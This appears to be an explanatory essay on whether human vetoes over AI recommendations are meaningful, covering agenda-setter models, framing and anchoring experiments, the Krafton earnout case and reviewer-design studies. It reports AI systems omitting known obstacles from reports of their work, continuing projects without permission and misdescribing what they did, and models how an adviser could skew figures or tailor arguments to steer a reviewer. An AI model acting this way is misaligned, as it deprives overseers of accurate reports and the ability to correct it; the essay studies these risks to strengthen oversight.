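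The top row of the table shows that a better fallback weakens the proposer, and evidence from Oregon supports this. Before 1987, a school district whose voters rejected the proposed levy often fell back to little or no spending. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed at least the previous year's budget in cash terms. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the alternative. In a related theoretical result, Mylovanov's *Veto-Based Delegation* shows that a veto can work as well as any other workable arrangement if the person who holds it also designs the default. For the shop chain, that could mean deciding in advance that a vetoed closure leads to rent negotiations instead of another year on the same terms.

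### What the model leaves out

The agenda-setter model assumes that the AI knows exactly what the director will accept, and that the director knows her own ideal, gets one proposal and cannot make a counter-proposal. Rosenthal (2012) wrote in *The Setter Model* that it puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process. The original model also places the fallback outside the proposer's control. An AI that writes the summary doesn't control the fallback either, but it can influence what the director believes the fallback is.

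The ban on counter-proposals matters most. A director with the power to override can ignore the proposal and choose 90. In practice, she may not know that 90 is best, because finding out would mean redoing the analysis. In that case, Aghion and Tirole's model applies again.

The proposer can gain power when the director is unsure of her own ideal, even if she reasons perfectly and every fact she hears is true. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) models a proposer who decides what the person with the veto will learn. To apply this model to the shops, suppose the director thinks her ideal number is equally likely to be 80 or 120. On average 100 is best, so she rejects every closure. The AI then produces an accurate study showing which number is right. If it is 120, the AI proposes nothing and the chain stays at 100. If it is 80, keeping 100 shops is 20 too many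 and cutting to 60 is 20 too few, so she will accept 60, which is the AI's target. The AI now reaches its target half the time instead of never, and the director is no better off for knowing the truth. Kim and colleagues find that this ability to persuade helps most when the two sides are likely to disagree.

In this simple case, repeated proposals don't win further concessions from the director if she stays alert. Once the chain has 80 shops, she will reject 79. A committee is more vulnerable. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) shows that a setter who makes one proposal after another to a group of voters gets its favourite outcome whatever the starting point, if the range of possible policies is rich enough. The voters in the model are sophisticated, so the result doesn't depend on anyone being fooled. A board that votes on a long series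 of AI proposals may need to worry about this more than a single reviewer does.

Economists also disagree about whether a boss should keep a veto when the subordinate knows more. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) found that a boss who keeps a veto usually does worse than one who hands over the decision, unless their interests conflict severely. In *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, Marino (2007) found the opposite where the veto leads the subordinate to drop poor proposals he would otherwise have made. An AI system will drop such proposals only if its developers or users feed past vetoes back into it. Otherwise it will keep making them, and the veto will help only when the person holding it catches one.

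### No intent to mislead

These models apply even if the AI has no wish to deceive anyone. Romer and Rosenthal's typical agenda setter is a school superintendent who may sincerely believe that more spending is good for the community. A forecasting system can overstate the cost of keeping a shop just because nobody gave it the landlords' latest offers. If a supplier trains a system on which recommendations customers approved, the system could drift towards the most extreme plan that directors tend to accept, even if nobody told it to.

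Suppliers also shape what their models favour, usually for good reasons. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, one before and one after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Both ranked shareholders, employees, customers, local communities and sustainability in eight business decisions, such as how to cut costs. The raw model put shareholders first in 69% of its answers and customers first in 8%. After the training, shareholders came first in 28% and customers in 42%.

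Many people would prefer the second ranking. But a director who reads a recommendation built on it can't easily tell how much comes from her company's figures and how much from the supplier's training. Park calls this "stacked delegation", because the company delegates judgement to a system whose limits another company has set. Llama 3.1 is an old, small model, so current systems may have quite different priorities.

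### A test of a meaningful veto

A veto is meaningful if the reviewer's decision depends on the merits of the recommendation and not on how the system presents it. A company can test this by checking that the reviewer would have blocked the recommendation if it had been wrong, and would have made the same decision if the system had framed the same facts differently.

A director who approves everything would pass a test of whether framing sways her, since no wording changes her mind, but she would fail a test of whether she catches errors. Another director might block many bad closures and still be swayed by framing. Suppose he approves a closure when he reads that it will save £60,000 a year, but vetoes it when he reads that the chain would give up £900,000 in sales to save £60,000. If both summaries draw on the same file, his decision depends on the wording.

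Nobody can rerun a single decision to see what the reviewer would have done in other circumstances, so the evidence has to come from many cases. For example, testers can plant flawed recommendations or give comparable reviewers different versions of the same file. Courts sometimes look at patterns of outcomes too, as the judges in the SCHUFA case did when they considered what usually happened to people with low scores.

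Even a reviewer who passes may not make the decision. In the shop example with the true status quo, the director accepts 80 shops, would refuse 70 and isn't misled by the wording, so her veto is meaningful. But if the AI's objective had favoured 95 shops, the AI would have proposed 95 and she would have accepted that too. She sets the limits at 80 and 100, and the AI's objective determines the number within them.

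The test resembles a philosophical account of control over autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) argues that being "in the loop" is not enough, because a person can be present and able to act but lack the information or options to make a difference. It sets two necessary conditions for meaningful control. The "tracking" condition requires the people and machines together to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and facts. The "tracing" condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may hold her responsible for its effects.

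Tracking draws on the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which someone knows that a thing is true only if she would not have believed it had it been false. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate the idea with image software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was really detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A director who approves closures whenever the summary sounds confident is making the same kind of mistake, though she may be right for years before a confident summary turns out to be wrong.

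The account of meaningful human control differs from the veto test in whose reasons count. The system may follow the reasons of its designers or of lawmakers instead of those of the person operating it. A pricing system could be under meaningful human control without a veto if it reliably did what the board wanted and someone understood it and answered for it, and the veto test would not apply to such a system.

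Tracing identifies a problem that the veto test misses. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will deal with them, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No single person both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use, so the tracing condition fails. A retailer could easily have the same problem. The supplier may know that its forecasts leave out new housing and expect customers to check, while the director knows she must answer for closures but assumes that the forecasts cover everything.

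To pass any of these tests, a reviewer needs roughly the powers listed in the British regulator's draft guidance. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026), which is about scientific research, says she should also be able to see the objections to a recommendation, request further checks and escalate it.

### Is an AI summary any different from a staff memo?

Executives have long relied on memos that other people wrote. A chief executive who closes a factory has rarely studied the accounts herself. Her staff chose the options, summarised the evidence and worded the case, and some of them wanted a particular answer. Aghion and Tirole's examples all involve people, including top executives who rubber-stamp their divisions' projects. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) notes that boards of directors often can reject proposals but cannot adopt new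 ones of their own. If these count as human decisions, it seems odd to say that a decision based on an AI's summary does not.

The objection is right about the mechanism, since neither economic model depends on whether the proposer is a person. An AI may be a better adviser in some ways, because it has no career to protect and will write the case against its own proposal in seconds, as often as the director asks. But staff memos come with protections that an AI's summary may lack.

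Rivalry between departments can expose omissions. The finance department may want to close a shop that the property department wants to keep, and each has a reason to point out what the other left out. Park cites a 1999 argument by Dewatripont and Tirole that advocates produce selective information, but that competition between them limits this because the losing side can appeal. If both departments ask the same AI system to draft their memos, the director may receive two documents with the same omission. A company can restore some of the rivalry by having different people argue each side from different sources, but it has to do so deliberately.

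Staff also answer for their advice. An analyst who hides a landlord's offer risks her reputation and perhaps her job, and after a few years the director knows whose forecasts tend to be too high. A model faces no comparable penalty, and Park argues that a company can adjust its prompts and procedures but not the values that a supplier has trained into the model. This difference is smaller where a named employee has to check the AI's summary and sign it as her own. It is also easy to exaggerate, since many bad memos have never led to anyone losing a job.

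The third difference is the hardest for a single company to fix. Many firms now use the same few models, so their mistakes may coincide. Tony Bader, a technology executive, warns in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) that teams may converge on the same assumptions and become fragile when conditions change. His opinion piece offers no measurements, but Park's experiments give his warning some support.

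Park put 20 business dilemmas to several models. In one, contamination at a food plant was below the legal limit but rising, and the company could either keep producing and monitor it or stop and find the cause. The raw version of Llama preferred the more cautious or ethical option in 10 of the 20 cases. The trained version preferred it in 19, and small models from OpenAI and Anthropic preferred it in all 20. A company that asked a second supplier's model for an independent opinion would usually have received the same answer.

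The models differed more when Park added pressure, such as a warning that the company was close to bankruptcy. OpenAI's model then switched sides in 25% of the tests and Anthropic's in under 2%, so the choice of supplier still matters.

An analyst who overlooks new housing leads one chain to close the wrong shop, but if five competing chains rely on a model that makes the same mistake, all five may leave the same town. A director who looked at her competitors' plans before approving the closure would find they had reached the same conclusion, and would probably take that as a sign the forecast was right.

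## Does an AI's framing change what managers decide?

An AI's framing can change what people decide even when the facts and the recommendation stay the same. In one experiment, tailoring the argument to the listener raised the share of investors who changed their minds from 35% to 59%. In another, people found an AI's advice highly convincing, but the advice had no detectable effect on what they did with real money. Neither experiment tested managers at work. The most detailed evidence from inside a company comes from a court case.

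The framing of an AI's summary can sway a reviewer even if every sentence in it is true and several choices are reasonable, so she may find nothing to correct. In contrast, simple arithmetic would have exposed the wrong answers that Shaw and Nave's participants followed.

### The chief executive and the chatbot

In 2021 the South Korean games publisher Krafton bought an American studio, Unknown Worlds, for $500 million and promised up to $250 million more if the studio's games sold well. Each dollar of revenue above $69.8 million would add $3.12 to that further payment, up to the cap. The contract left the studio's two founders and its chief executive, Ted Gill, in control of operations, and Krafton could dismiss them only for serious misconduct. In *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc.* (2026), the Delaware judge who heard the later dispute, Vice Chancellor Will, reconstructs what happened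 largely from Krafton's own messages.

In May 2025 Krafton's finance team forecast that releasing the studio's next game in August would trigger a payout of about $192 million, or $242 million in the best case. Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, had led the purchase and feared that paying would make him look like a "pushover". He began to explore ways to avoid the payout, including dismissing the three executives. On 2 June Maria Park, the head of corporate development, warned him that if Krafton dismissed them for cause, it would probably still owe the money and might face a lawsuit and damage to its reputation.

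Kim then consulted ChatGPT. He complained to Park that it was starting to answer that the payout was "difficult to cancel". He later deleted the ChatGPT conversation, so the court knew of the answer only from his message to Park and his testimony.

He found the chatbot's later answers more useful. At its suggestion, he set up a task force, "Project X", to negotiate a deal on the payout or take over the studio. When he asked what Krafton should do if the talks failed, the chatbot gave him a "Response Strategy to a 'No-Deal' Scenario". Will found that Krafton followed most of the chatbot's recommendations over the next month.

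| What ChatGPT recommended | What Krafton did |
|---|---|
| Keep repeating that quality and fans' trust come first, and counter the image of a big company against a small studio | Posted a message to fans on the studio's websites, which falsely said the founders were considering an invitation to lead the new game |
| Lock down the publishing rights and access to the code | Locked the studio out of Steam, the online shop where it planned to release the game |
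| Prepare legal arguments and log all communications | Sent the founders a legal letter and collected evidence of one founder's film projects |

On 1 July Krafton dismissed all three executives. The only reason it gave was that they planned to release the game too early. In March 2026 the judge ruled that Krafton had broken the contract. She gave Gill his job back, extended the period for earning the payout by 258 days and left damages for later.

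Kim wanted to avoid the payment before he consulted ChatGPT, which is evidence against the idea that the chatbot led him astray. He had the authority to act, and the opinion describes nobody at Krafton who could have blocked him. ChatGPT's first reported answer also agreed with Park's warning, and Kim accepted neither.

Kim had already set aside the option of letting the studio release its game and paying what it earned when he asked the chatbot what to do if there was no deal. The summary that the judge quotes doesn't reintroduce that option. In the agenda-setter model, the proposer restricts the decision-maker's choices. Here Kim first restricted the chatbot's choices, and the chatbot then supplied a plan within them.

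The plan probably still affected how he pursued his aim. Park had told him that one route was risky and would gain little. The plan broke the same aim into practical steps and gave a respectable public reason for them, the quality of the game. Krafton might have locked the studio out of Steam anyway. The court didn't need to decide whether it would have, because Krafton broke the contract no matter who thought of the idea. In *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*, Mayer Brown lawyers Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger point out that the court used the chats as evidence of Krafton's motives and set no new legal standard for using AI.

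The case also shows how framing could reach a reviewer who never uses the AI. Kim passed the strategy to Richard Yoon, Krafton's head of strategy and operations. If Krafton's rules had given someone a veto and she had received only the strategy, she would have read a confidently worded plan without Park's warning or the chatbot's earlier answer. The framing would have come partly from the AI and partly from Kim, who chose which answer to forward.

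### Instructions and descriptions

An older experiment by Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, tested the wording of advice more directly. The team recruited 438 clinicians and 516 other people. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to an imaginary crisis hotline about a man with a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. They were told to call the police only if he might turn violent. The team randomly varied whether the summary described the man as Black or white and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

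One group decided without AI. The others saw advice from either a fair version of GPT-2, an early language model, or one the team had deliberately trained to suggest calling the police more often for Black or Muslim men. Some participants saw the advice worded as an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help"), and others saw it worded as a description ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence").

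The table gives the odds of calling the police on a Black man relative to a white man, and on a Muslim man relative to a man whose religion the summary did not mention. A figure of 1 means no difference, while 1.54 would raise a 50% chance of a police call to about 61%.

| Advice | Clinicians, Black men | Clinicians, Muslim men | Others, Black men | Others, Muslim men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
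| Biased AI, as an instruction | 1.54 | 1.49 | 1.55 | 1.72 |
| Biased AI, as a description | 1.12 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.83 |

Only the four figures in the middle row differ from 1 by more than chance would explain. The biased AI biased people's decisions when it told them what to do, and clinical experience did little to prevent this. It did not detectably bias their decisions when it described a risk.

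Softer wording also weakened good advice. When the fair version instructed clinicians to call the police, their odds of calling rose by a factor of 2.74, but a flag raised them by a factor of only 1.57. Among the other participants, an instruction raised the odds by a factor of 2.87 and a flag made no clear difference. If the shop chain's system wrote "this shop is at risk of losses" instead of "close this shop", the operations director would probably resist its bad recommendations more easily, but might also ignore more of its good ones.

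The experiment changed slightly more than the wording. People in the instruction groups saw a recommendation on every call, but people in the description groups saw nothing when the model favoured medical help. Each message was also a single line from GPT-2, while current systems can produce pages of argument.

*Owning Decisions*, a philosophy paper, argues that even systems that only supply information can favour certain goals and values, which may conflict with the decision-maker's own. Before the shop chain's system can flag a shop as "at risk", someone has to choose how many years of losses count and whether the shop's value to its town counts. The director may read the flag as a fact without knowing that someone made those choices.

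### An argument fitted to the listener

Current systems can also vary their arguments from reader to reader. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 American investors to rank three unnamed drug companies as long-term investments. The investors saw real market data and arguments for and against each company. They then discussed the choice with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and ranked the companies again.

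The software assigned the chatbot a ranking in rotation, regardless of what the investor thought, and the chatbot defended that ranking as its own judgement. For half of the investors, the chatbot also had a profile of their age, work, income, household and values, and tailored its arguments to it. For example, it might tell someone who cared about stability that they would "rather own something that lasts than chase a quick flip". The evidence and the order of the argument were the same for every investor.

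Of the investors who heard the tailored case, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the rest. On average, they also closed about 56% of the gap between their first ranking and the chatbot's, compared with about 37% for the others. Matching the chatbot's tone to the investor's personality had a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance.

Tailoring did not detectably change how investors rated the chatbot's correctness, intelligence or trustworthiness. They noticed that the chatbot was using their details but still reported feeling more influenced. Investors who started furthest from the chatbot's ranking moved most, even though they judged its advice less correct.

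Rahman and colleagues also instructed the chatbot to remind investors occasionally that the decision was theirs, because earlier research had linked such reminders to less resistance. All the investors received the reminders, so the experiment can't show what effect they had. But the words "the final decision is yours" at the top of a recommendation may make it easier to accept, so a company shouldn't assume that they make a reviewer more independent.

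An AI system with access to a company's email could tailor its case for closing a shop to each director, stressing cash to one who worries about debt and staff morale to one who worries about resignations. It could do this without making any false statements.

Tailoring changed how investors ranked the companies but not how likely they said they were to invest in them, and no money was at stake. Every investor saw the chatbot's full ranking beside their own, and there was no group without a chatbot. The experiment therefore measures the effect of tailoring, but not how much the ranking itself swayed people or how many would have changed their minds just by looking again.

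The effect could be larger in a company where a recommendation takes effect unless someone objects. The instructions told investors that keeping their first ranking and changing it were equally acceptable, so the experiment did not test persuasion combined with a default.

### Starting from the machine's number

Anchoring happens when a number people have seen pulls their later estimates towards it. For *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) ran an online game in which 69 participants made forecasts for a city. Participants made a first estimate, saw numerical advice and then made a final estimate. When they saw recommendations from two AI systems, they left about a third of the weight on their first estimate. A director who did the same, and who expected a shop to lose £30,000 when both systems forecast a £90,000 profit, would end up forecasting a profit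 of about £50,000.

She might think she had allowed for the systems' influence, since she moved only part of the way. Liu and Sinchaisri have a mathematical model of why this may not help against an adviser that expects it. Suppose she always takes the average of her own estimate, μ, and the system's figure, *S*. An adviser that wants her to reach the conclusion *r* then recommends

*S* = 2*r* − μ.

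If her estimate is £30,000 and the adviser wants her to conclude £60,000, it recommends £90,000.

A second opinion doesn't help if the adviser can predict it. Suppose the manager also asks another AI, which forecasts a loss of £40,000, and she gives all three figures equal weight. Expecting this, the adviser raises its own figure to £110,000, and she still arrives at £60,000.

The adviser has trouble steering the reviewer only when it can't predict whether she will seek a second opinion. If there is a one-in-two chance that she will, its best single figure is about £96,000. That figure leads her to £63,000 without a second opinion and £55,000 with one, and both miss the adviser's target. A reviewer who seeks second opinions unpredictably is therefore harder to steer than one who always or never does.

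This model assumes that the adviser knows how much weight she gives each source, which few real advisers do. The adviser can also aim for the truth. In the game, a simple rule shifted one AI's figure to offset the other's error, which made participants' final forecasts more accurate on average.

An AI's forecasts can also be biased in one direction without anyone intending it. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found that language models extrapolated too much from past trends when forecasting short-term share returns, although the returns on individual shares tend to reverse. The forecasts were too optimistic on the whole, and the ranges around them were too narrow. A manager who starts from such a forecast starts too high, and the narrow range may discourage her from adjusting it much. Shop sales may behave differently from shares,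 but a retailer could check for a similar bias by comparing its system's past forecasts with actual sales.

### Convincing advice that changed nothing

The clearest contrary evidence comes from an experiment with real money. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some had no advice.

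People rated the AI's advice as much more convincing than the human advice, by about 0.9 standard deviations, and rated the AI as more rational and trustworthy. But they gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance. This is weak evidence that AI advice has no effect, since the £4.60 gap between the AI group and the group without advice could be real.

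The AI had no side to argue, and it mostly adapted to the person it was talking to. When the team asked it to make the donation decision without a participant, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 tries. In conversations with participants, the amounts it suggested averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. It affirmed what the participant was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and it never challenged anyone outright.

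In the experiment with investors, the chatbot had a ranking to defend, which is probably the main reason for the different result. The tasks also differed. Most people have some idea of how generous they want to be, but few have a settled opinion of three unnamed drug companies. A system that recommends closing 20 shops is more like the chatbot with a ranking, because it argues for a definite proposal. A manager who talks through a plan he already favours is more like the donors. He may come away with better arguments for it, as Kim seems to have done.

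Managers may also be least suspicious of an AI that agrees with them and reassures them, though that is when they have most reason to be suspicious. Participants who felt that their adviser did this tended to rate it as less manipulative, whether it was an AI or a person.

In both experiments, people's opinion of the AI was a poor indicator of how much it influenced them. The feeling of control that Yan's participants reported was also a poor indicator.

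### What the report leaves out

A reviewer can question an argument or a number that she sees, but she is much less likely to catch an omission. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the November 2026 announcement of two models, promotes Astra for work such as valuation workbooks and investment memos, which managers read before they decide. OpenAI also reports that in two tests the models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

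According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI says extra instructions in its coding agent, Codex, substantially reduce the omissions. It is still looking for the cause, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

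Shortly before, OpenAI had met a related problem with another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In September 2026 it dropped its plan to release the model the following month. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had and had not done. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

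Suppose the shop chain tells its system to check the local planning register before it recommends a closure. In one town the register is offline, so the system assumes nobody is building new homes there and continues. If the report mentions the failure, the director can ring the council. Otherwise the report looks the same as one for a town where the system checked the register and found no new homes planned.

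Leaving out the obstacle always makes the work look more complete than it was, whether the missing register would have strengthened or weakened the case for closing the shop. A reviewer who thinks the checks are finished has less reason to make her own.

OpenAI tested what the models wrote, not how readers responded, so nobody can yet quantify the effect on managers' decisions. But a reader probably can't allow for an obstacle she has never heard of. The system's log may still record the failed attempt to open the register, but a director reading a one-page summary has no particular reason to check it.

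## What helps reviewers judge for themselves?

Reviewers judge more independently when they read the source material and form their own view before seeing the AI's recommendation. In experiments, similar designs weakened the influence of AI advice but did not remove it. Explanations of the AI's reasoning are less dependable, since they helped people in some experiments and led them to accept more wrong answers in others.

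### Judging first

If the operations director writes down "keep the shop open" before she reads the system's recommendation, she has her own reasons to compare with it. Her company also has a record of whether the recommendation changed her mind.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three "cognitive forcing" designs, which are meant to make people stop and think before accepting an AI's suggestion. They showed 199 Americans photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly three times out of four. In the first design, participants answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise their answer. In the second, they saw the suggestion only if they asked for it, and in the third, they waited 30 seconds for it. Other participants immediately saw the suggestion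 with an explanation.

| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Using a forcing design more than tripled the share of people who found the right answer despite wrong advice, but people with no AI still did much better on those questions. The three designs did not differ detectably, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting half a minute.

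Across all questions, forcing brought no clear gain. Judging from the figures, people in the forcing designs seem to have done slightly worse when the AI was right, at roughly 67% versus 72%. That trade-off suits decisions that are hard to undo, such as closures.

Buçinca and colleagues found that people who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A company that lets reviewers choose the screen they prefer may therefore get the one that protects them least. The evidence is weaker for the paper's claim that people gave their worst ratings to the designs that helped most. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, but the differences in average trust and preference were small enough to be chance.

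Experts who judge first also move towards the AI's answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made their own assessments and then saw the AI's. On average they moved about halfway to the AI's figure, and they gave it more weight under time pressure. The investors in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues also ranked the drug companies before the chatbot argued with them, and many still changed their rankings. Those with less investment expertise seemed easier to sway. No group in that experiment talked to the chatbot before ranking the companies, so it can't show how much ranking first protected the investors' judgment.

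A first judgment also helps the company distinguish reviewers who followed the AI from those who already agreed with it. The company can count how often a reviewer switches to the AI's answer, one of the measures in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025). If it later learns which answers were right, it can also count how often the reviewer kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses this measure in a study of advice from several AIs.

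Judging a case before seeing the AI's recommendation is harder with a veto than in these experiments. If the director receives only the shops that the system recommends closing, she knows its recommendation before she opens the file. The company can partly fix this by adding some shops that the system recommends keeping open, without marking which are which.

### Reading the sources before the summary

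The order in which people read information can matter as much as the content. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, asked 278 Americans whether they would buy products such as a camera and a dog lead for a friend. After seeing the Amazon listing, some participants read an AI summary of customer reviews and then four of the reviews, while others read the reviews first. The team made some summaries and reviews positive and others negative, so a summary sometimes contradicted the reviews.

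On a five-point scale, the summary moved people's opinion of a product by about 0.9 points when it came first and 0.4 points when it came second. The reviews had about the same influence in either position, and when the two conflicted, people sided more with the reviews. Negative summaries moved people more than positive ones, especially when they came first. A one-page case for closing a shop is a negative summary, so the director has a particular reason to read it late.

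People also underestimated how much the summaries influenced them. In about 28% of cases the summary had influenced them more than the reviews had, but they ranked it as more helpful in only 16%. A general warning to distrust AI might therefore have little effect, because many of these people already thought they were discounting it.

The purchases were imaginary, and four customer reviews take a minute to read. A shop's accounts take much longer, so a busy director will be tempted to start with the summary.

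In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 participants saw an AI's verdict on whether a claim was true, and either used the verdict or sent the claim for more research, a choice that resembles a veto. They could open the documents behind the verdict with one click. Whether the AI was right or wrong, participants named these documents as the most useful information, but they used the documents less often when the AI also gave an explanation in words.

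In early pilot sessions, people had no time limit and decided for themselves whether each claim was true. They often concentrated on the documents and gave the AI little attention. The team wanted to study how people evaluate an AI, so it changed the question and added a five-minute limit. A company that wants independent judgment could do the reverse and ask the director "Should this shop close?" instead of "Do you accept this recommendation?"

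A link to the evidence is a weaker measure. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that listing sources made people less likely to accept a language model's wrong answers. But Warren and colleagues cite a question-answering experiment in which people opened at least one source only 22–28% of the time, and they suspect the sources helped partly by looking credible. A link to the planning register at the end of a closure summary could reassure a director who never opens it.

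### Explanations and questions

An explanation ought to show a reviewer where the AI went wrong, but she has to check it. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people often take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent.

Evidence is mixed on whether explanations help reviewers judge AI recommendations for themselves. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) cites research on both sides. In an experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, wrong recommendations with simple explanations made the clinicians' choices less accurate. Another study found that explanations could reduce overreliance on AI when the task was hard, the explanation was simple and people had something to gain.

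These results may be consistent, because an explanation helps if it makes the answer easier to check and can do harm if it only makes the answer sound reasonable. "Sales fell 12% last year (see page 4)" helps the director more than a fluent paragraph about a difficult retail climate. She won't learn about a new housing estate from either if the system had no information about it.

The wording of a recommendation can help a little. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites a finding that people relied less on a language model's answers when those answers included first-person expressions of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure". This helps a reviewer only if those expressions appear in the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

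Some designers require reviewers to answer questions before they can approve. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They had 214 people review plans and drafts by OpenAI's GPT-4o for five writing tasks, and planted errors in three of the tasks. One group identified the assumptions behind each step of the plan, a second considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth answered no questions.

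People who identified assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and people who answered "what if" questions accepted it most often. But chance could explain the difference between either group and people who got no questions, so the paper's summary overstates the evidence by presenting the assumption questions as an effective remedy. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumption questions were associated with less accurate feedback than no questions. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful.

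GPT-4o wrote both the plans and the assumption questions, so an assumption it overlooked in a plan could easily be missing from the questions too. A company that wants such a checklist for shop closures should have its own staff write it, based on past mistakes.

### Evidence without a recommendation

The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a larger change in 2023. In his "evaluative AI", the system identifies the most plausible options and gives evidence for and against each, without recommending any. The person decides which to explore. A medical system would show a doctor that diseases A and C are both likely, with the evidence for and against each.

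*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) tested part of this proposal on 375 people in Germany. Participants used 20 facts, such as age and education, to estimate the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. More accurate estimates earned a bonus of up to £6. The error score in the table is the average squared gap between the estimate and the truth, so always answering 50% would score 0.25.

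| What participants saw | Error score (lower is better) | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| A recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| A recommendation and the evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request, as Miller proposed | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in accuracy could be due to chance, but the extra time spent reading evidence was not. Only 63% of the group that could request evidence looked at it for all four strangers.

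An earlier test had a better result. Participants in *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) judged how likely a house was to have a low, medium or high price. According to Kornowicz, those who saw evidence without a recommendation made better decisions and took no longer. They saw some of the evidence automatically, which may have helped. Both experiments used quick tasks, such as guessing a stranger's income. Miller had in mind infrequent decisions with more at stake, and closing a shop is closer to that.

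This approach removes one source of framing because the system no longer recommends an answer, but the system still selects the evidence. It also gives the AI less authority. If the system sets out the case for and against closing each shop, the director makes the decision herself and has no recommendation to veto. That may be the better arrangement for 20 closures a year, but it would be too slow for thousands of prices.

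### Someone to argue the other side

A company can also assign a colleague or a second AI to argue against each recommendation. This opponent can frame the decision differently and point out options that the first AI's summary left out. To do this well, the opponent needs information from outside that summary, because someone who reads only the summary will argue only from what it includes.

The EDPS recommends a related measure, the "four-eyes principle", under which two people examine each important decision. The second person can review the first one's decision, or both can judge separately, which takes more work but prevents the first opinion from influencing the second. The EDPS does not say how many more errors a second reviewer catches, so the case for this measure rests more on reasoning than on results.

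A second AI is much cheaper, but it may miss the same mistakes as the first. Suppose 10 of 20 mistaken closures result from faulty reasoning and the other 10 from facts missing from the company's data. A second AI that catches 80% of the reasoning mistakes but uses the same data will catch eight of the 20. Using another supplier's model doesn't add the missing facts, and Park's experiments found that models from different suppliers often choose the same option. The second AI would do better if it had its own access to planning records and landlords' letters and didn't see the first AI's summary.

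A capable opponent assigned to argue against a recommendation can make a weak objection sound strong, so the director may veto closures she should have approved. She should ask the opponent for a fact she can check, as she should with the original recommendation.

### What the company can change

The EDPS lists 12 assumptions about human oversight that it considers unsafe. They include the assumptions that a system will hand over unusual cases to a human, that a decision isn't automated if someone supervises it, and that people and machines work better together. The EDPS also rejects the idea that oversight can make up for a bad system. It advises companies to presume that the system is in effect deciding when reviewers rely heavily on its recommendations.

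The paper also cites an experiment in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions. They were no more likely to follow a fair AI system's recommendations than an unfair one's, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A better screen would not have solved that problem, so reviewers also need instructions on what to protect, and they need safeguards against penalties if their veto is to be binding.

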